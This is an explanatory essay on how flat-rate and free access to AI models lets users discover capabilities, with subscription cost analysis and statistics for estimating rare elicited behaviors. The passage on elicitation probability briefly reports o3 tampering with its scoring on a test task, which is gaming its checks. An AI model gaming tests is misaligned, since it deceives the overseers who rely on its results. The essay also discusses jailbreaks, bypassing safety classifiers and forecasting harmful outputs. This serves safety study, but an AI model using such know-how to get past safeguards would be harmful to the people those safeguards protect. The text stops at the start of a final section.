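# Cheap mass access to AI models as a way of discovering what they can do

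## What cheap mass access is, and two views of its effects

Mass subsidized access means that the general public can use an AI model for free, or for a flat fee well below the list price of heavy use. Many people then try the model, and some discover abilities that its developer had not announced. In April 2025, for instance, ChatGPT users found that OpenAI's new o3 model could often tell where an ordinary photograph was taken, according to PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025). The o3 system card (OpenAI, 2025), a safety document published two days before that article, covers whether the model will identify people in pictures but does not mention identifying places.

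Everyone who uses an AI model is also testing what it can do, knowingly or not. People who work on AI safety disagree about the effects. Users could serve as a very large unpaid test team, or dangerous uses could spread quickly to many people before anyone responsible has noticed them.

### How a hosted model reaches people

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers or a cloud company's. The user sends a request, called a prompt, and the model returns a response. Because every request passes through those servers, the host can log it, block it or close the user's account. These controls don't apply when someone downloads a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs them on their own computer.

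The most familiar way to use a hosted model is through a chat application in a browser or on a phone. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (2025) that o3 was available to anyone on ChatGPT's $20-a-month plan when he tried the photo-guessing himself. Software companies more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests, and they pay by the token, a fragment of text. An agent subscription adds a harness, software that gives the model tools, memory and the ability to act repeatedly, so it can open files, run programs, look at the result and try again.

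A new model can become available through all of these routes within days. In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations first. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access over the following days to ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, and to customers of its own API and of Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish release (whether a model is available at all) from access (whether people have the money, skill and software to use it). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is free to download, but *Beyond Release* puts the cost of the graphics chips needed to run it at $200,000 or more. People can use a closed model through a chat window without special hardware or programming. In a conference talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025)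 asked an audience of specialists who had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one themselves. Far fewer had hosted one. For the general public, the chat window is almost the only means of access, and a flat fee removes most of the remaining cost.

### Why the developer does not have a full list

A model's abilities come from training rather than being written in one by one, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do. Getting a model to show an ability, through wording, repeated tries, tools or extra software, is called elicitation, and a test that does this badly will miss some abilities. In the o3 system card, OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because other prompts, longer runs or a different harness might bring out behavior that neither its own testers nor its outside partners saw.

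The same card shows how much the set-up can matter. OpenAI's testers asked o3 to break into a simulated network resembling a small online shop's, with thirty trials in each of three conditions. Given only the goal, o3 never succeeded. With a rough plan, it got further but still never succeeded. When the testers supplied part of the code for a solution, it succeeded fairly often. Arguably, the code supplied the ability more than it revealed it, and OpenAI did not treat the result as a sign of high risk. Still, a user somewhere may supply the same code. Tools had a smaller and less consistent effect. On a set of unpublished questions about laboratory know-how, a web browser raised o3's score by 7% but did not improve the score of the smaller o4-mini.

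A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so whether a user sees a behavior also depends on chance. The elicitation probability is the chance that one response to a given query shows a specified behavior. METR, a research nonprofit that tested o3 before its release, caught the model gaming its tests in about 1% of all attempts. On one task, making a piece of graphics-chip code run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, so someone who tried that task once would most likely have seen nothing wrong.

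Casual testers can also see an ability that is not there. Willison had to switch off ChatGPT's memory before his photo experiments, because otherwise the model used his earlier conversations to guess where he was. PetaPixel counted five of ChatGPT's eight answers as correct, but one of the five named the right city and the wrong park. ChatGPT's wrong answers also sounded as confident as its right ones.

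### What users find, and how it spreads

Capability discovery means finding that a model can do something its developer had not known about, tested or announced. The definition covers all three cases because outsiders can rarely tell them apart. For example, the o3 system card does not mention identifying locations, but someone at OpenAI may still have noticed that the model could do it. When journalists asked, the company readily listed "identifying locations in emergency response" among the benefits of the new models.

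Users can also find a harmful use for an ability that everyone already knew about. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on January 1, 2025 had worked on his plan with ChatGPT. Solaiman cites the case to argue that a chat window makes any model easy for a non-technical person to use, not to blame the model's abilities.

A model's safeguards can fail without revealing anything new about its abilities. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak does this for a whole class of harmful behaviors. Before releasing o3, OpenAI tested a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer even unsafe requests, on questions about biological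 threats. That version scored above 20% in every category of question, while the public version consistently refused the operational questions. A later jailbreak that got the public version to answer them would have exposed a flaw in its refusals, but OpenAI would already have known how well the model could answer.

The distinction affects how the developer can respond to a discovery. If someone finds a hole in the safeguards, the developer can try to patch it. If someone finds a harmful use for a known ability, such as discussing travel or chemistry, the developer can hardly remove the ability, so it has to rely on usage rules, monitoring and account bans. A new ability may need no response, or the developer may need to add a test and reconsider whether the model should be public.

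Discovery, the first find, is also distinct from diffusion, when many people repeat it. The two are easy to confuse because diffusion makes the news. Using o3 to work out where photographs were taken became a craze in April 2025, but TechSpot, relaying tests by the news site TechCrunch, reported that the older GPT-4o reached the same answers more often than not, and faster. If so, the public had already had the ability for some time, and the craze largely spread the knowledge that it existed. The thousandth person to repeat a trick shows the developer very little that the first did not, but each repetition of a harmful trick is another chance of harm.

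Diffusion can lead to discoveries, though. In late 2025 Liam Price, an amateur, and Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate, started a trend by giving a free version of ChatGPT open problems chosen at random from a list of conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In April 2026 Price, by then using a ChatGPT Pro subscription that an AI researcher had given him, got a proof of a 60-year-old conjecture from a single prompt, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. Price did not know the problem's history, but Barreto saw that the answer was special, and experts had to extract the idea from a badly written proof. An output becomes a discovery only when somebody recognizes its value, and a large group of users may well produce valuable outputs that nobody recognizes.

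### The case for learning from broad use

OpenAI releases successive models to the public in order to learn from real use, a policy it calls iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment*, an OpenAI post from around March 2025, explains the reasons. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or beats people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a single jump. If that were so, a developer could only practice for it, by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant, as OpenAI did when it first held back its GPT-2 model. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. It argues that the way to make the next system safe is then to learn from the current one, and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." It also intends gradual release to give society time to adapt and to let people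 enjoy the benefits.

The argument holds only if each model resembles the next closely enough for the lessons to carry over. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models useful but not definitive. If the lessons do carry over, the benefit comes mainly from finding flaws early. When a flaw surfaces in a weak model, it does limited damage and the developer learns what to look for, whereas the same flaw could do great harm if it were first discovered in a strong model.

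Mass access also greatly increases the time spent searching for what a model can do. In one campaign before o3's release, testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological information out of OpenAI's models. Sixty thousand members of the public would match that total by using a model for one minute each. They also try tasks that no test team would think of. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) describes the company's surprise when people who had never opened a command line used Claude Code, its agent for programmers, to tidy folders and write spreadsheet formulas. Fortune (2026) mentions others who used it to file taxes, book theater tickets and monitor tomato plants. Anthropic then built Cowork, a version for non-programmers.

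OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) restated the principle: "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." The evidence for this came from limited, monitored use inside the company, so it supports learning from deployment much more strongly than it supports deploying to everybody. It also points to a limit on what the public can contribute, because people can't find the flaws of a model they have never used, and labs often have an internal-public gap, a difference in capability between the models they use themselves and those the public can use.

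Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objects to where the company's 2025 post puts the burden of proof. He reads it as favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That is a serious worry for a policy of learning by release, because under such a rule the evidence would tend to arrive after the model is out. The post does say that if risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might restrict a model to trusted users or release only the tools the model had produced.

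### The case against relying on the crowd

Those who hold the opposing view note that people who sign up for a chatbot take on no duty to report what they find. Someone who works out how to trace strangers from their holiday pictures can tell OpenAI, publish the method, or keep it secret and use it. Some users intend harm from the start, and convenient access helps them too. Solaiman and colleagues point out that simple interfaces open models to malicious people with few technical skills, and that high costs for large or high-quality outputs can deter such people. Subsidizing access weakens this deterrent by lowering those costs.

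The developer also sees only part of how people use its model. Solaiman argues that a service that receives millions of queries a day is very hard to monitor, and harder still in languages with little written material to train on. In Anthropic's study of Cowork, for example, an automated system sorted 1.2 million sessions sampled in May 2026 into 20 preset categories of work. To protect privacy, no analyst read any individual session. Anthropic capped the sample each hour, so busy hours were underrepresented. It started the study window at May 11 because the shares of the categories had shifted around then in a way that looked like a change in its own labeling. The system would presumably have put a use nobody had imagined into the closest category. The study shows that a company can have data on over a million sessions and still be badly placed to notice something new. It is poor evidence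 of how well Anthropic catches attackers, because it was about office work, not misuse.

Almost everyone on both sides accepts that users discover things models can do. They disagree mainly about how quickly those discoveries spread and problems get fixed, and about how harmful the worst discovery could be. Knowledge of a problem can spread among users before the developer learns of it, and during the fix delay, which is the time between the developer learning of the problem and an effective repair. When a misuse is minor or reversible, having more users search is probably worth the exposure, but when a single successful misuse could be catastrophic, learning from the first one is too late. This is the main argument for staged release, which means giving a model to small or trusted groups first and widening access in steps.

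### What makes testing count as red-teaming

In red-teaming, people are authorized to try to make a system fail, and they record and report the results so that someone can fix it. Ordinary use of a chatbot can go on for years without meeting all of these conditions.

Authorization means that the developer has agreed to the attempt. For o3, OpenAI gave outside testers an interface that showed answers from several unnamed models side by side, including near-final versions of o3. Authorized testers get access that the public never gets, and they are protected, whereas a stranger who probes the same weakness may lose their account. The stranger may also be testing a model that behaves differently. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse more when it has flagged a user as potentially high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

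A record of tests has to include the failures because a model's responses vary. A screenshot of one success doesn't show how likely the prompt is to elicit that response unless the tester also noted the wording, the model version and the number of tries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes newer jailbreak tests that give a budget of n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

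The report must reach someone who can act on it, preferably before it reaches people who would exploit it. A viral post reaches attackers as soon as it reaches the developer. In the thousand hours of biological testing on OpenAI's models, the testers flagged 309 unsafe conversations to the company.

Repair is the purpose of the other three conditions. OpenAI replayed those 309 conversations through a new monitor that can block answers, and it caught all but four (98.7%). The company warned that a replay can't show what attackers would try after being blocked, and said it relied on human monitoring for that. It also checked whether old vulnerabilities were still fixed in GPT-6 Astra by re-running jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

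## How flat-rate pricing increases experimentation

Most people who try something odd with an AI model use their own time and money, so the price of another attempt affects how much they try. A customer who pays by the token has to decide before each task whether it is worth the money, and an idea with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working will seldom seem worth even a dollar. For a subscriber, another attempt below the plan's usage cap adds nothing to the bill, and any unused allowance lapses when the cap resets, every few hours or every week. It is then reasonable for the subscriber to send an agent off on a long task that will probably fail, run one prompt twenty times, or leave something going overnight out of curiosity.

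Under flat-rate pricing, someone still has to think of each task and read the result, and near the cap a speculative attempt uses up allowance that the subscriber may want for work. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* page for its coding agent listed limits of 15 to 80 messages to GPT-5.5 every five hours on the $20 plan and 300 to 1,600 on the $200 plan, with additional weekly limits possible. The ranges are wide because one message may be a request for a small script and another for a long-running task.

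### The SemiAnalysis test

In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis measured how much use the caps allow. It bought every paid subscription that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to individuals, ran long coding tasks on each until it hit the weekly limit, and calculated what the same tokens would have cost through the API. SemiAnalysis found that a $200 plan allowed about $8,000 of tokens a month from Anthropic and $14,000 from OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*. The usual guess had been about $2,000. Codesota (2026) lists the results for all six plans, and Tom's Hardware gives SemiAnalysis's estimates of how much of the allowance a subscriber can use before the company loses money.

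| Plan | Monthly fee | Maximum use at list price | Multiple of the fee | Estimated break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | $400 | 20 | 20% of the allowance |
| Claude Max 5x | $100 | $2,000 | 20 | 20% |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | 40 | 10% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $700 | 35 | 11.4% |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | $3,500 | 35 | 11.4% |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | 70 | 5.7% |

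The most expensive plans carry the largest discount per dollar, and the people who buy them are presumably the likeliest to use it.

### From allowance to attempts

The financial data company PitchBook (2026) treats 60,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output as representative of one attempt at an agent task. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* puts the price of a million tokens at about $10 for input and $50 for output on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and about half as much on Claude Opus 4.8. At Opus 4.8's rates, one attempt costs about 60 cents, split evenly between input and output.

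At 60 cents an attempt, $200 spent through the API buys about 330 attempts. The $200 Claude plan allows up to $8,000 of usage a month at API prices, or about 13,000 attempts at one and a half cents each. The $20 plan allows about 670 attempts, compared with 33 for the same money through the API. Longer tasks reduce the number of attempts but don't change the ratio between subscription and API use. These estimates assume that the plan's usage limits weight tokens in the same proportions as API prices, which may not be exactly true.

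Thirteen thousand attempts a month is about one every three minutes, day and night, which no one could keep up by typing. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* points out that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. In practice, only people who automate their experiments can use the upper part of the allowance.

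The flat fee helps most with tasks that usually fail. A model that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so a task that works one time in fifty costs about $30 at list price. On the $200 plan, the same attempts use 75 cents' worth of a fee the user has already paid. PitchBook warns that failures tend to be correlated, because a model that misreads a task is likely to misread it again. The real number of attempts can therefore be higher, which gives a customer who pays by the token more reason to give up early.

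### Why the true subsidy is unknown

The $14,000 is the list price of a subscriber's whole allowance, not what OpenAI spends to provide it. Tom's Guide notes that list prices are well above the cost of the computing. Some large customers also pay less than list price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of posted API prices, lists several kinds of discount that can lower the actual price, including enterprise agreements whose terms are mostly private.

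SemiAnalysis's break-even points are weaker evidence about costs than they seem. In every row of the table, the company breaks even when a subscriber's usage, valued at list price, reaches about four times the fee. Assuming that serving a token costs a quarter of its list price on all six plans would give the same result. On that assumption, a subscriber who exhausts the $200 plan costs Anthropic about $2,000 a month or OpenAI about $3,500. If serving costs were a tenth of list price, the figures would be $800 and $1,400.

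The heaviest users are almost certainly subsidized, since a fully used $200 plan would break even only if serving cost no more than 2.5% of list price at Anthropic, or 1.4% at OpenAI. But most subscribers use far less than their caps allow. The companies may well profit from them, in which case light users are paying for some of the heavy users' experiments.

In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Simon Willison, who describes himself as a power user, put his usage at about $1,000 a month at list price with each company. He had said in April 2026 that he paid $200 a month for Claude. His Claude usage is an eighth of the plan's ceiling and slightly past the point where SemiAnalysis thinks Anthropic starts to lose money.

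### Free tiers and promotions

According to Willison, OpenAI reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, but only 50 million paying consumer subscribers. The free tier therefore lets far more people experiment, roughly 850 million, but each of them gets much less use. OpenAI offers Codex on its free plan for "quick coding tasks". Free access brings in people with unusual questions, and the expensive plans let a much smaller group pursue a question through thousands of attempts. Liam Price, for instance, had moved from the free version to a Pro subscription by the time he got his Erdős proof.

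Promotions temporarily increase the allowance. In spring 2026 OpenAI doubled the Codex usage included in its $100 plan until the end of May and offered new business customers two free months of Codex. Tom's Guide explains such offers as a way to build habits and win market share while the competition is still open. If so, the extra experimentation is a by-product of marketing and can shrink when the marketing budget does, even if people are still exploring what the model can do.

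Price changes can alter who experiments with AI models. In April 2026, Anthropic's pricing page briefly showed Claude Code as unavailable on the $20 plan. The company said it was running a test on about 2% of new individual sign-ups, and restored the page within hours. Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, objected that the difference between $20 and $100 is significant for most people, especially outside high-salary countries. He had just taught journalists to analyze data with coding agents, and said he would not teach them a course that required a $100 subscription. The head of engineering for Codex responded to Anthropic's test by promising to keep Codex in the free and $20 plans.

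### Evidence that price changes behavior

In the clearest case, users in early 2026 connected flat-rate Claude plans to OpenClaw, an open-source agent harness, and left it running around the clock. *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports an estimate that more than 135,000 copies were running when Anthropic banned such tools in April. Probably few hobbyists would have done this if each attempt had cost 60 cents.

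Businesses that pay by the token can use up their budgets quickly. Axios relayed a report that ServiceNow and Uber had already spent their AI budgets for the whole year, and Tom's Hardware described large technology companies retreating from "tokenmaxxing", the practice of using as many tokens as possible. Still, SemiAnalysis, after talking to large companies, estimated that the biggest customers provide most API revenue and are very unlikely to cut back in 2026. Meta was spending about $50,000 a year per employee at list price. Per-token prices don't seem to deter organizations that expect a large return, but they probably matter much more to individuals who are only curious.

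These cases don't isolate the effect of price. People who buy a $200 plan already intend to use it heavily, and OpenClaw was new and exciting as well as cheap to run. A proper test would give similar users the same model under different pricing and compare what they tried.

### Whether subsidies matter while prices fall

AI is also getting cheaper for users without a subscription. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes work by the research group Epoch AI on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye estimate that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

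At that pace, list prices would fall 40-fold in about 17 months and 70-fold in about 20, matching even a large discount. So for any fixed level of ability, the subsidy brings cheap mass experimentation forward by a year or two at most. Anyone relying on high prices to keep a dangerous ability out of most people's reach should not count on much longer than that.

Zhu's figures suggest a much slower decline. Adjusted for model quality, posted prices per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and not at all in the last six months. At that rate, a 40-fold reduction would take more than seven years. The two estimates differ largely because Epoch tracks the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Zhu also did not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but had only one set of token counts,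 from summer 2026, and says these data cannot be used to test Epoch's result.

Epoch's measure is more useful for someone who will switch to whichever model is cheapest. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article used up a $10 monthly credit in a few hours when GitHub's coding assistant moved to usage-based pricing. They switched to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 and used 305 million tokens for about $3.50. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that some experimenters now depend little on a subsidy.

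However, neither trend helps much at first with discovering what a new model can do. No cheaper model can match it yet, and Fable 5 cost about twice as much as the model before it. According to Roodman and Bye, prices fall fastest soon after a level of performance is first reached, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, but even then a 40-fold reduction takes about ten months. With a subscription that includes the newest model, users can make thousands of cheap attempts without that wait, while the developer has the least experience with the model. The subsidy therefore helps discovery most in the first months after release.

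AI companies have been losing large amounts of investors' money, so part of the fall in list prices may itself be a subsidy, as Nils Lehr noted in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. Prices could then rise again if investors lost patience, at least at the companies that depend on them.

### The limits companies have added

Anthropic has changed its rules for automated use several times. In early April 2026 it barred subscribers from using their plans to power outside agent tools, which it said put an "outsized strain" on its systems. In May it reversed the ban, VentureBeat reported, but said this use would be covered by a separate monthly credit. According to Zed, a code editor whose users the change would have affected, the credit was to equal the price of the plan ($20, $100 or $200), with further use billed at standard API rates.

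Anthropic's planned change would have cut the attempts a subscriber on the $200 plan could make through an outside tool from about 13,000 a month to about 330. Anthropic's own tools would have stayed on the flat rate. But the company paused the change on June 15, the day it was due to start, and automated use continued to count against the ordinary subscription limits. An October update to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) added monthly API credits to the larger plans and still allowed automated use under the subscription limits. Anthropic still forbids outside developers from routing their own customers' requests through a subscriber's plan.

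The general caps have also changed. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a permanent 25% increase in Claude Code's weekly limits, replacing a temporary 50% increase. Anthropic acknowledged in the notice that this was a 17% reduction from the level at the time. Reece (2026), who quoted the notice on a personal blog, had to read it several times before realizing that it announced a reduction.

The reason for these limits seems to have been a shortage of computing power. Anthropic gave that reason for the ban, and Axios reported that the company was struggling to find enough capacity for its many heavy users. The May plan also suggests this, because it would have let people run any amount of automated work through outside tools as long as they paid list price. Anthropic would have been unlikely to propose those terms if it had mainly been worried about what the tools might do.

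A usage cap meant to save money can also slow misuse, since an attacker on a subscription has the same cap as everyone else. But it slows harmless experiments just as much, and an attacker with money can buy more usage. Anthropic took a more selective approach in October, when it lifted the five-hour cap for verified accounts on its $200 plan, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Some newer accounts can remain under the cap. Verification could help keep out abusers as well as save computing power, but the weekly limit stayed the same, so the change only affected how quickly subscribers can use their allowance.

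## How the odds of discovery grow with the number of attempts

If one attempt brings out a behavior with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then *n* attempts all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is one in ten million. A developer who runs a million test queries before release has about a 10% chance of seeing the behavior. By the time the public has sent 100 million queries, somebody has almost certainly seen it.

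If each attempt has probability *p* of producing a behavior, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is roughly *n* times *p* while *n* is well below 1/*p*, so doubling the attempts doubles the chance. The chance reaches about 63% when *n* equals 1/*p* and 95% at about three times that number. A test that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. A developer who doesn't see the behavior in a million queries can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about three in a million. If *p* were that high, 100 million public queries would produce the behavior about 300 times.

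Spending $200 through the API buys 330 attempts, which by the same formula give a 3% chance of finding a behavior that appears once in 10,000 attempts. The flat-fee $200 Claude plan allows 13,000 attempts, which raises the chance to 73%.

Ordinary tests are too small to reliably show differences between models that rarely fail. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares models that all score above 99.9% and estimates that their failure rates differ by a factor of up to 2.4. On a test of 1,000 questions, each of those models would make less than one mistake on average. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once a model is in wide use.

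### Repeating a query and varying it

Real queries vary widely in their chance of bringing out a given behavior. The formula still works if every attempt uses a new query drawn at random, with *p* as the average over all queries. It overstates the chance if someone draws one query at random and keeps repeating it.

For example, suppose one wording in 1,000 works 10% of the time and the others never work, so the average *p* is one in 10,000. Ten thousand attempts with different wordings then have a 63% chance of at least one success, while ten thousand repetitions of one randomly chosen wording have a 0.1% chance, because that wording probably never works. A crowd therefore has an advantage over a single subscriber with a script, since different people phrase things differently without trying to.

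Repetition helps when most queries have a small chance of eliciting a behavior rather than none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful help on 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave harmful help at least once on 74% of the requests. The figure for Phi-4 rose from 1% to 27%, and for Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 18%.

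Small changes in wording also had large effects. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, write 25 plain paraphrases of each request, none meant to trick the model being tested. For one request, the most effective paraphrase raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests, but to 61% when the researchers used the most effective paraphrase of each. A developer who has measured *p* for one wording therefore knows little about its value for other wordings of the same request.

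### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

A developer can't send a billion test queries but may be able to extrapolate from a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, base the forecasts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* on elicitation probabilities, which carry more information than a single pass-or-fail result.

They define the worst-query risk as the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries, which is roughly how well the best prompt works. The aggregate risk is the chance that the behavior appears at least once when each query gets one response. It equals 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), the opening formula with a separate *p* for each query. They also forecast how often a query's elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.

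To make a forecast, they convert each elicitation probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out the very small values. They then look at *S*, the share of queries that score above a given level. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect that among the highest scores the logarithm of *S* falls in a nearly straight line:

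log *S* = *a* × score + *b*, where *a* is negative

The researchers call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a probability distribution whose upper tail has this shape. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Now let *Q* be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. For that score *S* is 1/*n* by definition, so

log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

−log *n* = *aQ* + *b*

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

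Jones and colleagues print the last line with the sign of *b* reversed, apparently by mistake. The version above is from *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). Converting *Q* back into a probability shows that each tenfold rise in *n* divides −log *p* by the same number.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The top query in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* of 0.000001, and the top query in 1,000 has 0.0001. This means −log₁₀ *p* falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold rise in the number of queries, *n*, divides it by 1.5. The last three rows of the table below continue this pattern. The right-hand column shows the aggregate risk if the pattern holds for all queries.

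| Queries | −log *p* of the top query | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 0.065 | 74% |

With the sign as printed, the same data would give a worst-query risk of about 99% at both 100 and 10,000 queries. The measured value at 100 queries was one in a million, so the researchers presumably used the correct sign in their experiments.

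In this example, a million queries give a 74% chance that somebody sees the behavior, even though the best prompt among them works only about one time in 15. About three-quarters of the expected sightings come from queries that each work less than 2% of the time. Someone who sees the behavior this way may be unable to reproduce it and may take it for a fluke. A prompt that works one time in 15 is reliable enough to pass on to others.

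### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues picked 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. They treated a small batch of queries as the developer's test and a much larger batch as public use. In most experiments they measured the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, or a key word in it, because they could calculate this without sampling thousands of answers.

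Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all settings, including tests with as few as 100 queries, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If those last two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities, however, were so small that even a thousandfold error made no practical difference. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

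A fixed sentence is a poor test of whether a model gives real help, since the model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers per query and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but they extended to only 10,000 queries. When no test query worked half the time but a later one did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

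In another experiment, they tested whether many cheap attempts beat a few good ones. With a fixed budget, a tester could buy queries written by Sonnet or 10 to 100 times as many written by the cheaper Haiku. In one example, Sonnet's queries were individually better, but ten times as many from Haiku produced a more effective prompt. The forecasts were right about which option was better 63% of the time, not much more than the 54% a tester would get by always choosing the option that won more often. They were right 79% of the time when the two results differed more than a hundredfold.

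The models in these experiments date from 2024, and the simulated attackers wrote each query without seeing how the model had answered the last one. A real person reads a refusal and changes the next attempt, so may succeed much sooner than forecast. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, which a developer can't do before the public has started using a model.

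Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open-weight models. One reason may be that the test lacks a rare kind of input. In their main language-model experiment, one kind of attack made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, and a line fitted to the other prompts could not predict how well the attack would work. The forecast may also be too low because the scores can bend upward from the line.

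Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model so that its worst behavior is easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error of the forecasts to about a third, in a model far smaller than commercial ones. A forecast from a developer's own test set probably understates what the public will find, because a large crowd is good at supplying rare kinds of input.

### Measuring rare behavior without waiting for it

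A developer with access to the model's weights can measure small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, and sample from the copy. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to produce it relative to the copy, so an answer that is 1,000 times more likely from the copy counts as one-thousandth of an answer. The weighted average estimates the original model's elicitation probability.

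This method matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. It can supply the measurements of whole answers that Jones and colleagues found impractical to collect on a large scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise suggests using its estimates of single rare events in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

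Angell and colleagues then tried to predict the worst case among new queries. If a share *F* of queries has an elicitation probability at or below some level, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds that level is 1 − *Fⁿ*. They estimated *F* from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases, and the predictions matched the other 70% well. But they describe a random split, with 25 paraphrases of each request, so nearly every request probably appeared in both groups. If so, the result shows that the method works for new wordings of the same requests, but not that it works for new subjects. The experiments also covered only small models answering single questions without a separate reasoning step, and used another AI model to judge which answers were harmful.

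People without access to a model's weights can still estimate the probability of some rare behaviors. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, and search for similar prompts that produce even more extreme responses. They repeat this several times, then estimate the probability by multiplying the shares of prompts kept at each step. If each step keeps the most extreme tenth, for instance, four steps reach behavior with a probability of one in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, and their tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In those two models, however, they measured excessively long answers, and the prompts were artificial strings of tokens. They warn that the probabilities don't estimate how often real users would see the behavior.

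### Who finds a flaw first

All these methods count discoveries no matter who makes them, but it matters a great deal whether the finder reports a flaw or uses it. The following calculation is a made-up illustration.

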